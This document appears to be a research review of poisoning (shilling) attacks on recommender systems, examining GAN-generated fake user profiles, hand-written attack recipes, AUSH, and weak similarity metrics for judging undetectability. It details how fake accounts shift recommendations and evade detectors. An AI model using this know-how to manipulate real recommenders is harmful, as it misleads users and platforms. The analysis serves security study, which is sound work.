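# Poisoning recommender systems with training data made by generative adversarial networks

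## Recommenders, fake users and generative adversarial networks

A recommender system is software that ranks the items in a large catalogue for each user. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films, and some programming tools to suggest software libraries. Most of these systems learn from what earlier users rated, bought or clicked. Anyone with an account can add to this data, so a seller can open fifty accounts, invent a history for each, and use them all to promote one product. Researchers call this a poisoning attack, which means adding false data to the training set, the data a model learns from, to change what the model learns. The older name in this field is a shilling attack. A profile is everything one account has given the recommender, usually a list of items with ratings or clicks, and the invented histories are called fake profiles.

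The first studies of such attacks date from 2002, according to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a review by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024). For years researchers created fake profiles using fixed rules, which made them easy to spot. Around 2019 some researchers turned to generative adversarial networks (GANs), the kind of neural network best known for generating realistic images of people who do not exist. A GAN learns to imitate its training examples, so one trained on real profiles might produce fake ones that pass for real and still change what the system recommends to other users.

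Early evidence that sellers manipulate recommender systems was thin. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, reported that Amazon had found some abuse of its recommenders at least twice. Their research group ran MovieLens, a film recommendation site, where one long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. Lam and Riedl looked hard and found no sign of it. Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from experiments on public datasets, in which they act as the attacker.

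### How a recommender predicts a rating

Collaborative filtering predicts how a user will rate an item from other users' ratings, without using a description of the item. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides collaborative filtering methods into neighbourhood methods, which compare users or items directly, and latent factor models, which reduce the ratings to a short list of numbers for each user and each item.

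The classic neighbourhood method finds the *k* users whose past ratings correlate best with those of user *u* and who have rated item *i*. It then averages their opinions:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\hat r_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour *v*'s actual rating, $\bar r_u$ and $\bar r_v$ are the two users' average ratings, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between them. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything high.

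Suppose three neighbours rate a film 2, 2 and 3. For simplicity, assume they are all equally similar to the user and have the same average rating as the user, so that the corrections cancel. The prediction is 7/3, or 2.33. An attacker then adds two fake users with the same similarity and average rating, who both rate the film 5. The prediction rises to 17/5, or 3.4. The difference, 1.07, is the prediction shift. If the method used only three neighbours and the fake users were slightly more similar than the real ones, they would replace two of the real neighbours, and the prediction would rise to at least 4.

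Lam and Riedl found no protection from a larger neighbourhood when they repeated some of their experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20. The differences were very small, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

Fake users affect recommendations only if they become neighbours of real users. Practical versions of the method reduce the similarity between two users who have rated few items in common, so an account whose only rating is a 5 for the target item has no influence. A fake profile must therefore somewhat resemble real ones to have any effect, even when it doesn't need to avoid detection.

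A second neighbourhood method compares items instead of users. It predicts a user's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films, where two films count as similar if people tend to rate them alike. Attackers have less influence over these predictions because they cannot alter the ratings that real users have given.

Matrix factorisation is the best-known latent factor model. With the refinements that Koren and colleagues describe, it predicts

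$$\hat r_{u,i} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

The first three terms are the average of all ratings, an offset for the item and an offset for the user. In Koren and colleagues' example the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average, and a critical viewer named Joe runs 0.3 below, which gives 3.9. The last term adds Joe's particular taste. The vectors $q_i$ and $p_u$ hold perhaps 20 to 100 numbers each, and their product is large when the film has a lot of what the user likes. Training picks all these values to minimise the squared error over the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values:

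$$\min \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \left(r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2+\|p_u\|^2+b_i^2+b_u^2\right)$$

Every fake rating adds a term to this sum. Suppose the model predicts 2 for an item that a fake user has rated 5. Training reduces that error partly by raising $b_i$, which raises the item's predicted rating for everybody, and partly by turning $q_i$ towards the fake user's vector, which raises the prediction for real users with similar taste. Training can also raise the fake user's own offset $b_u$, which doesn't help the attacker. The other ratings in the fake profile limit this increase because they constrain what kind of user the account appears to be.

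### Fake profiles written by hand

The standard description divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote (a push attack) or demote (a nuke attack). Selected items tie the profile to a particular audience, and filler items make it look ordinary. The rest of the catalogue stays unrated. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) still divides the rated items this way and gives each part its own probability distribution.

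Fillers make up most of a fake profile. In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a recommender trained on MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Each of their fake profiles had 90 fillers, 3 selected items and 1 target.

Four hand-written recipes serve as the usual baselines. In a push attack all of them give the target the highest possible rating.

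| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the mean of all ratings | The overall mean and spread |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own mean | The mean of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, at the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items a chosen audience likes, at the top rating | The lowest rating | What that audience likes |

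Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average versions under the names RandomBot and AverageBot. They added up to 100 fake users to a dataset of 7,463 real ones. Against the user-comparing method, 100 AverageBots shifted predictions by a mean of 1.30 points on a five-point scale, and 100 RandomBots shifted them by 0.83. Against the item-comparing method, the shifts were 0.47 and 0.07, and Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer that method.

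The bandwagon attack does not need the items' mean ratings. It fills a fake profile with ratings of best-sellers, which many real users have also rated. The profile therefore overlaps with those of many users and, as *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) explains, is likely to become their nearest neighbour.

Researchers developed the segment attack while looking for a weakness in recommenders that compare items. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues picked out users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*). Their fake profiles rated such films and the target film at 5 and other films at 1, which made the target's ratings look much like a horror film's. The attack had a modest effect on users in general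 and a far stronger one on the horror fans, who were the most likely to buy the target film.

These attacks were effective but conspicuous. Lam and Riedl's bots rated all 3,404 films in the dataset, while the average real user had rated about 134. Lam and Riedl pointed out that an operator could catch the bots simply by looking for accounts with absurdly many ratings. Shorter profiles remove that clue, and Mobasher and colleagues reported that the average attack can work just as well against recommenders that compare users when each fake profile rates only a small subset of the items.

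The deeper problem is that one rule generates all the profiles. Fifty bandwagon accounts share the same favourites. Their filler ratings vary around a mean but lack the correlated likes and dislikes of a real person, who may love westerns and avoid musicals. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of personalisation, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, note that a fixed pattern stops working once defenders have deciphered it. Attackers can modify the rule by hand, but one such variant, in *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015), disguises the average attack with another fixed rule. It draws filler items only from the most popular ones, since real viewers also tend to rate popular items.

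In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), Burke, Mobasher and colleagues described the opposite extreme from these recipes, which they called the perfect knowledge attack. Its profiles match the real ones exactly in their distribution of items and ratings, except for their bias towards the target. Burke and colleagues thought it unrealistic that an attacker could craft profiles so accurately. A generative model offers a way to learn that distribution from data instead of specifying it by hand.

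### Size, success and what the attacker knows

Attack size is the number of fake profiles, which some papers give as a percentage of all profiles. Profile size is the number of ratings in each fake profile. Increasing either takes the attacker more effort and raises the risk of discovery, so an attack's results are hard to judge without knowing both. Lin and colleagues used 50 profiles throughout, which is about 5% of the users in MovieLens 100K.

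Two measures of success recur. The prediction shift for a target item *i* is the average change in its predicted rating over a set of users *U*:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat r'_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\right)$$

where the prime marks the prediction after the attack. The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of users whose top *K* recommendations include the target. For recommenders that serve programmers, it is the share of software projects.

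A large prediction shift may not produce a single hit. The film in the example above went from 2.33 to 3.4, but it will still not appear in a user's top ten if ten other films have higher predicted ratings. The two kinds of measure can also rank attacks in opposite orders. Against item comparison, Lam and Riedl's 100 AverageBots moved predictions much further than their 100 RandomBots, but the RandomBots raised the number of target items in users' top 40 by 229%, compared with 117% for the AverageBots. Both increases start from a very low base of about a quarter of a target item per list. A hit ratio is hard to interpret without its value before the attack, because a popular target will already appear in some users' lists.

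How much the attacker knows matters as much as how many accounts the attacker controls. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the structure and the parameters of the victim model, the recommender that trains on the poisoned data. In a grey-box attack the attacker knows which algorithm it uses but not the parameters. In a black-box attack the attacker knows neither. Wang and colleagues' formal definition of poisoning makes plain why this matters:

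$$D_M = \arg\max_{D_M} L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*), \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}\big(f(D, D_M)\big)$$

The attacker looks for the fake data $D_M$ that best achieve the attacker's goal, given the parameters $\Theta^*$ that the recommender *f* learns from the real data *D* and $D_M$ together. An attacker who cannot inspect *f* cannot solve the inner problem of finding $\Theta^*$. Such attackers usually train a surrogate recommender instead, hoping that fake data that work against it will also work against *f*.

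A "black-box" attacker doesn't know the model but may still need data from the target system, as does every hand-written and GAN-based attack in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. Lin and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers can get this data by arguing that any user can generally see other users' ratings. That is reasonable for a site with public reviews, but much less so for a shop that keeps its purchase records private.

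### How a GAN works, and why ratings are difficult for it

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with a comparison to counterfeiters and police. One network, the generator *G*, turns random noise *z* into a sample. The other, the discriminator *D*, receives a sample *x* and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pits them against each other over a single quantity:

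$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when *D* gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total, then adjusts the generator to lower it. The generator improves using the discriminator's gradients, which indicate how a small change to a generated sample would make it look more real, and never uses the real data directly.

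For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of the generated samples. A sample four times as common among real data as among generated data gets 0.8. The game has its optimum where the two distributions are equal, and there the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything. For fake users that would be a remarkable result: no detector that examined profiles one at a time could beat a coin toss.

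The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step, neither of which holds in real training. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives a toy game in which two players, each adjusting a single number by gradient descent, circle the solution forever, and says that no theory predicted whether GAN training should converge. A generator can also collapse, producing the same output from many different noise inputs. In a shilling attack, this would produce fifty nearly identical accounts, the same flaw that the hand-written recipes have.

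Ratings and item choices are discrete, which makes it hard to train a GAN on them. An image generator can make a pixel slightly brighter and learn from the change in the discriminator's output, but a film is either on a list or not. Changing a rating from 4.1 to 4.2 doesn't help if both round to 4, because the discriminator then receives the same profile and the gradient is zero. *Adversarial Training of Word2Vec for Basket Completion* (2018), which concerns predicting the missing item in a shopping basket, calls standard GAN training infeasible on discrete data for this reason. Deldjoo and colleagues' *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) describes two solutions. The generator can pick actual items at random and use the discriminator's output as a reward, as in reinforcement learning, or it can use Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation of the choice, during training.

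Rating data is also sparse. In MovieLens 100K, 93.7% of the possible ratings are missing, and in the Amazon car-products data that Lin and colleagues also used, 99.6% are. Unlike an image, which has a value at every pixel, a user profile is mostly blank, and the pattern of blanks is a large part of what makes it look like a real person's. In MovieLens 100K, the generator has to learn this pattern from 943 profiles.

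One remedy is to copy the pattern of blanks from real users. CFGAN, a GAN that makes recommendations, multiplies each generated profile entry by entry with a real one, so that items the real user never touched drop out, as described in *An Evaluation Study of Generative Adversarial Networks for Collaborative Filtering* (2022). Bobadilla, Yera and colleagues (2023), who wanted artificial datasets for research rather than attacks, avoid the sparse data altogether in *Creating Synthetic Datasets for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They first train a factorisation model to represent every user and item as a short vector, typically of five to ten numbers, and then train the GAN on those vectors. Because the generator never outputs exactly the same vector twice, a clustering algorithm must finally decide which near-identical vectors count as one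 user or one film.

### The claim

Lin and colleagues made the case for GANs as a weapon in its full form. They reported that their system, AUSH, had a noticeable effect on a wide range of recommenders while being "virtually undetectable by the state-of-the-art attack detection model". There is a tension in that. The minimax formula has no term for the target item, and a generator that reached its optimum would produce ordinary users who promote nothing in particular. The attacker has to add the promotion, and every addition is a step away from the real data. The claim holds only if four separate premises do:

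1. Generated profiles resemble real ones, on some stated statistical measure.
2. They still move the recommender once they carry the attacker's rating of the target, by enough to change what users see and at a realistic attack size.
3. They do so on systems the attacker cannot inspect, and not only on the surrogate model that helped to shape them.
4. Resemblance defeats detectors. This needs evidence of its own, because a detector is free to use features that the generator never learned to match, or to compare accounts with one another instead of judging them singly.

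## What it means for a fake user to resemble real ones

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, described their work as the first to use a GAN to generate fake users for an attack on a recommender. The fake users had to be indistinguishable from real ones "based on reasonable metrics" and worsen the recommender's predictions for chosen users or films. They also claimed the first machine-learned attack of any kind on recommenders. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as learning, because Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, had already shown how an attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute harmful ratings while mimicking normal users. The 2018 paper added a network that learned the mimicry from data.

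### Users as images

Christakopoulou and Banerjee used DCGAN, a GAN made of convolutional layers, which slide a small window over an image and learn patterns among neighbouring pixels. To use it on user profiles, they turned each profile into an image. MovieLens 100K has 1,682 films, so they folded each user's row of ratings into a rectangle of 29 by 58 pixels. Each pixel's brightness was the user's rating of one film, with 0 for an unrated film. They then rescaled the values from the range 0 to 5 to the range −1 to 1. They did the same with MovieLens 1M, a set of a million ratings by 6,040 users, whose profiles became rectangles of 34 by 109.

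This is a crude fit for ratings data. The scale places "has not rated it" one step below "hated it". Neighbouring pixels are films with neighbouring catalogue numbers, so there is no particular reason to expect a five-by-five pixel window to contain related films. The design does avoid the problem of discrete ratings, because the generator can output any value between −1 and 1, and the values are rounded to whole stars only later, when the recommender trains on them.

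The generator's early output was noise. After 100 passes through the data, Christakopoulou and Banerjee thought its pictures looked like those of real users. A scatter of 3,706 dots is hard to judge by eye, so they also generated 700 fake users and compared them with the real ones numerically.

### Editing the ratings by trial and retraining

Christakopoulou and Banerjee considered adding the attacker's goal of harming a chosen film to the GAN's training, but chose a simpler two-stage procedure. They first finished training the GAN and drew 64 fake users from it, then edited those users' ratings to harm the film. The 64 accounts made up about 6% of all users in MovieLens 100K and 1% in MovieLens 1M.

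The victim model was matrix factorisation. The attack was white-box, since the attacker knew the real ratings, the model and how the operator trains it, and could therefore add any fake ratings, rerun the training and read off the new predictions. The attacker lacked only a formula for how a prediction changes when a fake rating changes, because a fake rating affects predictions through a whole training run.

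The attacker therefore estimates the response by experiment. Let *Z* be the table of fake ratings, with 64 rows and 1,682 columns, and let *f*(*Z*) be the quantity to be lowered, such as one film's predicted score for one user after training on the real and fake ratings together. The attacker changes *Z* a little, retrains, and checks how far *f* has moved. The table has 107,648 cells, too many to test singly, so each trial changes many cells at once according to a pattern $Z^{(h)}$. The patterns come from a singular value decomposition of *Z*, a standard method for finding the main ways in which the rows and columns of a table vary together. The results combine into an estimated gradient:

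$$\nabla f(Z) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\left[f\!\left(Z+\alpha Z^{(h)}\right)-f(Z)\right]Z^{(h)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Each step takes *K* + 1 retrainings, one for the current table and one for each pattern. In the attacks on a single film and user *K* was 5 and there were up to 21 steps, so an attack could need 126 short retrainings. Each of them started from an earlier solution to save time.

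After each step the attacker moves the ratings in the direction that lowers *f* and clips them to the range from 0 to 5. Clipping prevents impossible ratings, such as minus two or nine stars, but it cannot keep fake ratings distributed like real ones, which is the purpose Christakopoulou and Banerjee give for it. The discriminator plays no part in the editing, so nothing keeps an edited profile close to the real data, and the only way to know whether it still resembles real profiles is to measure it.

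### What the attack achieved

The main experiments were nuke attacks, which try to push a film down.

| Goal | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one film's predicted score for one user | 70 films | 2 |
| Remove a user's top film from first place | 135 users | 1 |
| Remove a user's top film from the top ten | 55 users | 2 |
| Lower a film's average score among users who had not rated it | 29 films | 6 |

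The counts for scores are generous because Christakopoulou and Banerjee counted any fall as a success, even though the attacker aimed to lower the score by a full point. Of the 29 films in the last row, only 6 reached the intended drop, 17 fell by less, and 6 stayed level or rose.

The attacks on top films are more persuasive because they changed what a user would have seen. *A Little Princess*, one user's first recommendation, lost first place at step 17 and left the top ten at step 19. Christakopoulou and Banerjee also compared the film's score with its score after adding the 64 users as the GAN had produced them, which matters because adding any 64 accounts alters a model somewhat. The gap between the two scores widened as the editing went on.

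Lowering a film's average score proved hard because the fake users could not move everybody's scores in the same direction. For the film *Mille bolle blu*, the average fell by 0.2, while individual users' scores followed different trends. An attacker may not need to lower the average, though, because only people with high predicted scores would receive the recommendation. Christakopoulou and Banerjee therefore tried targeting the one user with the highest predicted score for *The Joy Luck Club*. The film's average predicted score fell by only 0.48 among all users who had not rated it, but it fell by 8 among the five predicted to like it most and rose by almost 6 among the five predicted to like it least.

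A fall of eight points on a five-star scale calls for caution. Matrix factorisation does not limit its predictions to a fixed range, and this model had 40 numbers for each user and each film with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of only 0.001, so little constrained its predictions. In later experiments on groups of films, Christakopoulou and Banerjee raised the penalty to 0.1 and trained the model for longer. The largest fall in a group's average score was then 10.9%, for the films with the highest predictions before the attack. The comparison is rough because those experiments had a different goal, but it suggests that part of the eight-point fall came from the model's instability.

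The same editing procedure can also help users. Christakopoulou and Banerjee used it to equalise the model's average error for women and men. The error fell from 1.299 for women and 1.339 for men to 1.281 for both. They also tried to raise the hit ratio for particular age groups, but the improvement on the ratings used in the editing did not carry over to other ratings from the same groups.

The study is good evidence that an attacker who can rerun the victim's training at will can change chosen recommendations. But it gives no evidence about what the GAN contributed, because Christakopoulou and Banerjee tested no hand-written attack for comparison. The editing stage could equally have started from average-attack profiles. Any contribution from the GAN would have to come from making the fake users resemble real ones.

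### The measures of resemblance

For each film, Christakopoulou and Banerjee counted the share of real users in each of six categories: unrated, and one to five stars. Call these shares $P_j(r)$ for film *j*. The same count over the fake users gives $Q_j(r)$. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TVD}_j=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r=0}^{5}\left|P_j(r)-Q_j(r)\right|$$

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Halving the sum avoids counting each discrepancy twice, since a surplus in one category is matched by a shortage elsewhere. A value of 0.1 means one fake user in ten would have to change their entry for the film for the shares to match.

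The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, $M_j=\tfrac12(P_j+Q_j)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_j=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}P_j(r)\log\frac{P_j(r)}{M_j(r)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}Q_j(r)\log\frac{Q_j(r)}{M_j(r)}$$

Using the average avoids a division by zero when, say, no fake user gave the film three stars. The divergence is 0 for identical shares and at most log 2, or 0.693 with natural logarithms. Christakopoulou and Banerjee averaged both measures over all the films. On MovieLens 1M, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence fell to approximately 0 by the end of the GAN's training, and both averages stayed close to 0 while the researchers edited the ratings.

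In their conference slides, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*, presented GANs as a good fit because the attacker wants to minimise this divergence. The theory supports them up to a point. Putting the best possible discriminator into the GAN formula turns it into

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}},p_g)-\log 4$$

so a generator facing an ideal discriminator does minimise a Jensen-Shannon divergence. But that one compares whole profiles, with every combination of 1,682 entries counted as a separate possibility. The divergence that Christakopoulou and Banerjee measured compares one film at a time and then averages. *Structured Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data* (2024) places measures for synthetic data on a spectrum from single columns to the full joint distribution, and both of their distances belong at the single-column end.

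Their third comparison does involve combinations. They computed a matrix of correlations between films for the real users and another for the fake ones, and found that the ten largest eigenvalues of the two matrices were similar. Each eigenvalue gives the strength of one pattern of shared variation, such as a tendency for the same people to rate many action films highly.

### Accounts that rated nothing

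The two test cases here, this one and the profiles drawn film by film, are this report's reasoning, not published results. They test how good a score a plainly unrealistic set of users can get.

Take accounts that have never rated anything. No real profile in MovieLens 100K looks like this, since GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, removed everyone with fewer than 20 ratings. But 93.7% of the cells are blank, and the rating frequencies in RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k Details* divide up the rest, which gives these averages per film:

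| Users | Unrated | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Rated nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Difference | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The differences add up to 12.6 percentage points, so accounts with no ratings have a total variation distance of about 0.063 (half the sum), or 0.126 if the sum is not halved. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is between 0.022 and 0.044. On MovieLens 1M, which RecSysWiki lists as 95.5% empty, the total variation distance would be about 0.045. All these values look close to zero on a scale that runs to 1.

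Stranger fake users also score well under the same arithmetic. Fake accounts that rate each film exactly as often as real users do, but always give it one star, score 0.059. This is slightly better than the empty accounts, because a few real ratings are also one star. If a set of fake users rates every film no more often than real users do, it can't score worse than 0.063, whatever ratings it gives.

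The averaging also hides the attack. If all 64 fake users give the target film the same extreme rating, that film's distance may approach 1, but as one film in 1,682 it adds at most 0.0006 to the average. An attacker could change 16 of the roughly 106 ratings in an average-sized profile and shift the average distance by less than 0.01. The flat lines that Christakopoulou and Banerjee saw during the editing are therefore weak evidence that the edited profiles still looked natural.

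A distance near zero rules out profiles that rate the whole catalogue, as Lam and Riedl's bots did, because those would score above 0.9. The DCGAN started from noise and evidently learned to leave most of each profile blank. Showing more than that requires comparing its score with the score of empty accounts and that of a fresh sample of real users, which will be slightly above zero by chance. "Approximately 0" is too vague to place between them. Lin and colleagues later measured 0.113 for DCGAN profiles on MovieLens 100K, using a formula printed without the halving, so the nearest comparison is the 0.126 of accounts that rated nothing.

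### Profiles that match film by film

Suppose an attacker knows the exact shares for every film and builds each profile by drawing at random, one film at a time. If 30% of real users have rated a film, each fake user has a 30% chance of rating it, and the fake star ratings also follow the real frequencies. With enough such users, both distances approach zero, which is the best any generator could do on these measures.

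The fake profiles still don't resemble real ones, because each rating is drawn independently. If the same 30% of real users rated both a film and its sequel, only 9% of fake users would rate both, and 21% would rate the sequel alone. Similarly, a fake user who likes one western is no more likely to like another. The profile lengths are also unrealistic. They average about 106 ratings, as in the real data, but independent draws give them a standard deviation of at most about 10. Almost every fake user would have between 75 and 137 ratings, while some real users have only 20.

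This procedure uses no neural network. It is close to the old average attack, but uses the full set of frequencies instead of each film's mean. Since a fixed rule can achieve a perfect score, a good score can't show that a GAN has learned the correlated tastes that fixed rules lack.

Writing about generative models, Riasat (2026) proves in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* that two datasets can have exactly the same distribution for each variable and still have opposite correlations, so that a line fitted to one slopes up and a line fitted to the other slopes down. Riasat also proves that the gap between their covariance matrices can be arbitrarily large. This second result requires the variance to grow without limit, which a five-star scale doesn't allow, but correlations can reverse even on a bounded scale.

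The eigenvalues are a better test. Independent draws have no shared patterns, so in a large sample all the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix would be near 1, whereas real tastes produce a few large ones. The comparison is weaker as Christakopoulou and Banerjee describe it, because they write the matrix as $Z^{\top}Z$ without first subtracting each film's average. The largest eigenvalue of that product partly reflects the averages, which independent draws also match. They also report eigenvalues only for the GAN's unedited profiles, not for the edited ones used in the attack.

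Matching eigenvalues would not settle the matter anyway. Riasat's bound runs in one direction:

$$\left|\lambda_k(\Sigma_P)-\lambda_k(\Sigma_Q)\right|\le\left\|\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\right\|_F$$

Here $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the covariance matrices of the real and synthetic data, $\lambda_k$ is the *k*-th largest eigenvalue, and the right-hand side is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the matrices' entries. If the matrices are close, their eigenvalues must be close, but very different matrices can share the same eigenvalues. Suppose a western and a musical have identical rating frequencies in the real data, and a synthetic copy swaps their columns in every profile. Each film's rating frequencies stay the same, and so do the eigenvalues, because they don't depend on which column belongs to which film. But in the copy, fans of westerns love that musical and no longer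 love that western.

Comparing the covariance matrices entry by entry, as Riasat recommends, would reveal the swap. But covariance measures only linear relationships between pairs of variables, so the comparison can miss other differences. Riasat notes, for example, that two datasets with the same covariances can differ in how often extreme values occur together.

### Resemblance and undetectability

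Total variation distance would bear directly on detection if it were computed over whole profiles. It would then be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and fake distributions give to any one event, including the event that a particular detector flags a profile. If this distance were 0.05, a detector that judged profiles one at a time and wrongly flagged 5% of real users could catch at most 10% of the fakes, whatever its design.

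The distance averaged over films gives no such limit. The distance for a single film can never exceed the distance for whole profiles, because looking at one film discards information. A high film-by-film distance therefore means that a detector could work, but a low one does not indicate how well the best detector would do. In the sequel example, the distance for each film is zero, yet checking the two films together would separate many of the fakes.

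Nobody can measure the whole-profile distance directly, because six possible entries for each of 1,682 films allow $6^{1682}$ possible profiles, and MovieLens 100K contains only 943 of them. Researchers instead run particular detectors and count the profiles they catch, so their findings apply only to those detectors. Christakopoulou and Banerjee ran no detectors. In the abstract of *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019), they promise profiles that "remain unnoticeable", by which they mean that the profiles' distribution stays close to the real one.

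Even if whole fake profiles matched real ones perfectly, a detector could use other evidence. The MovieLens files record the time of every rating, but Christakopoulou and Banerjee's fake users have no rating times, so an attacker would have to invent them. Sixty-four profiles edited to push down the same film may also have too much in common, even if each looks plausible alone.

Whether fake users go undetected also depends on how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. MovieLens 1M has 6,040 real users, and the attack added 64 fake ones. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 of the real users, so even if it caught every fake one, more than four in five of the accounts it flagged would be real.

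## Building fake users from the histories of real ones

Christakopoulou and Banerjee's generator had to produce a profile's 1,682 entries from random noise. Lin and colleagues' system, AUSH (Augmented Shilling Attack), instead copies most of each fake profile's ratings from one real user, whom they call the template, and uses a neural network to add a few more.

Attacks on recommender systems drew on the histories of real users before they used GANs. *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* lists three "power user" attacks, each built on the 50 most influential real users. One measures influence by total similarity to other users, another by the number of neighbourhoods a user belongs to, and the third by the number of ratings. AUSH instead picks its templates at random from all users with enough ratings.

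### How AUSH assembles a profile

On MovieLens 100K a finished profile has 94 ratings, which AUSH puts together in four steps:

1. It picks a random real user who has rated at least 94 films.
2. It keeps 90 of that user's ratings, chosen at random, as fillers. The stars stay as the real user gave them, and everything else becomes blank.
3. The generator reads the 90 ratings and returns ratings for three selected films. These are the most frequently rated films in the target's own category, and they are the same in every fake profile.
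4. The target film gets five stars.

The generator is a large network for producing only three ratings per profile. It has five hidden layers, and the first alone has more than 670,000 weights.

Three losses guide the training. The adversarial loss is the standard GAN formula, applied to real and fake profiles. The reconstruction loss rewards the generator for guessing how the template user really felt about the selected films:

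$$L_{\text{recon}}=\mathbb{E}_{u'}\sum_{j\in T_{u'}}\left(\hat x_{j,u'}-x_{j,u'}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat x_{j,u'}$ is the generated rating and $x_{j,u'}$ the real one. The set $T_{u'}$ contains the selected films that the template user has rated, plus a random sample of those the user has not, which count as 0. The shilling loss pulls the generated ratings of all the selected films, the set $S$, towards the top rating $Q$:

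$$L_{\text{shill}}=\mathbb{E}_{u'}\sum_{j\in S}\left(Q-\hat x_{j,u'}\right)^2$$

Its purpose is to reach people who already like the selected films, as in the segment attack.

AUSH adds the three losses with equal weight, so minimizing the total means a compromise between the last two. Suppose the template user gave a selected film three stars. Without the discriminator's loss, the sum $(\hat x-3)^2+(5-\hat x)^2$ is smallest at four stars, halfway between the user's real rating and the five stars useful to the attacker.

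None of the losses includes the target film or a recommender, so the generator gets no signal about whether the attack works. Any effect on the target comes from the five-star rating in step 4 and the other ratings in the same fake profile. AUSH rounds the generated ratings to whole stars only after training. A follow-up from the same group, *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022), lists this as a flaw because training cannot correct for the rounding errors.

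### Fifty fake users against four recommenders

Lin and colleagues added 50 fake users to each of three datasets: MovieLens 100K, the film ratings site FilmTrust (780 users) and Amazon's car products (2,928 users). They trained four victim models on the clean data, then retrained them from scratch on the poisoned data. One model, NMF, is matrix factorisation restricted to non-negative numbers. Another, NNMF, replaces the product of the user and item vectors with a neural network. The other two are autoencoders, networks that compress a list of ratings and rebuild it with the gaps filled in, one using each user's ratings and the other each item's.

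These are the results on MovieLens for five randomly chosen target films, measured over all users:

| Victim model | Shift, AUSH | Shift, average attack | Shift, DCGAN | HR@10, AUSH | HR@10, average attack | HR@10, DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1.75 | 1.78 | −0.01 | 0.185 | 0.179 | 0.000 |
| NNMF | 1.40 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| User autoencoder | 1.62 | 1.02 | −0.22 | 0.201 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
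| Item autoencoder | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.000 |

Against ordinary matrix factorisation, AUSH only matched an attack that Lam and Riedl described in 2004. It did better against the neural models, most clearly against the user autoencoder, where it put the target in the top ten for one in five users, compared with one in 43 for the average attack. Against the item autoencoder, it shifted predictions further but produced slightly fewer hits.

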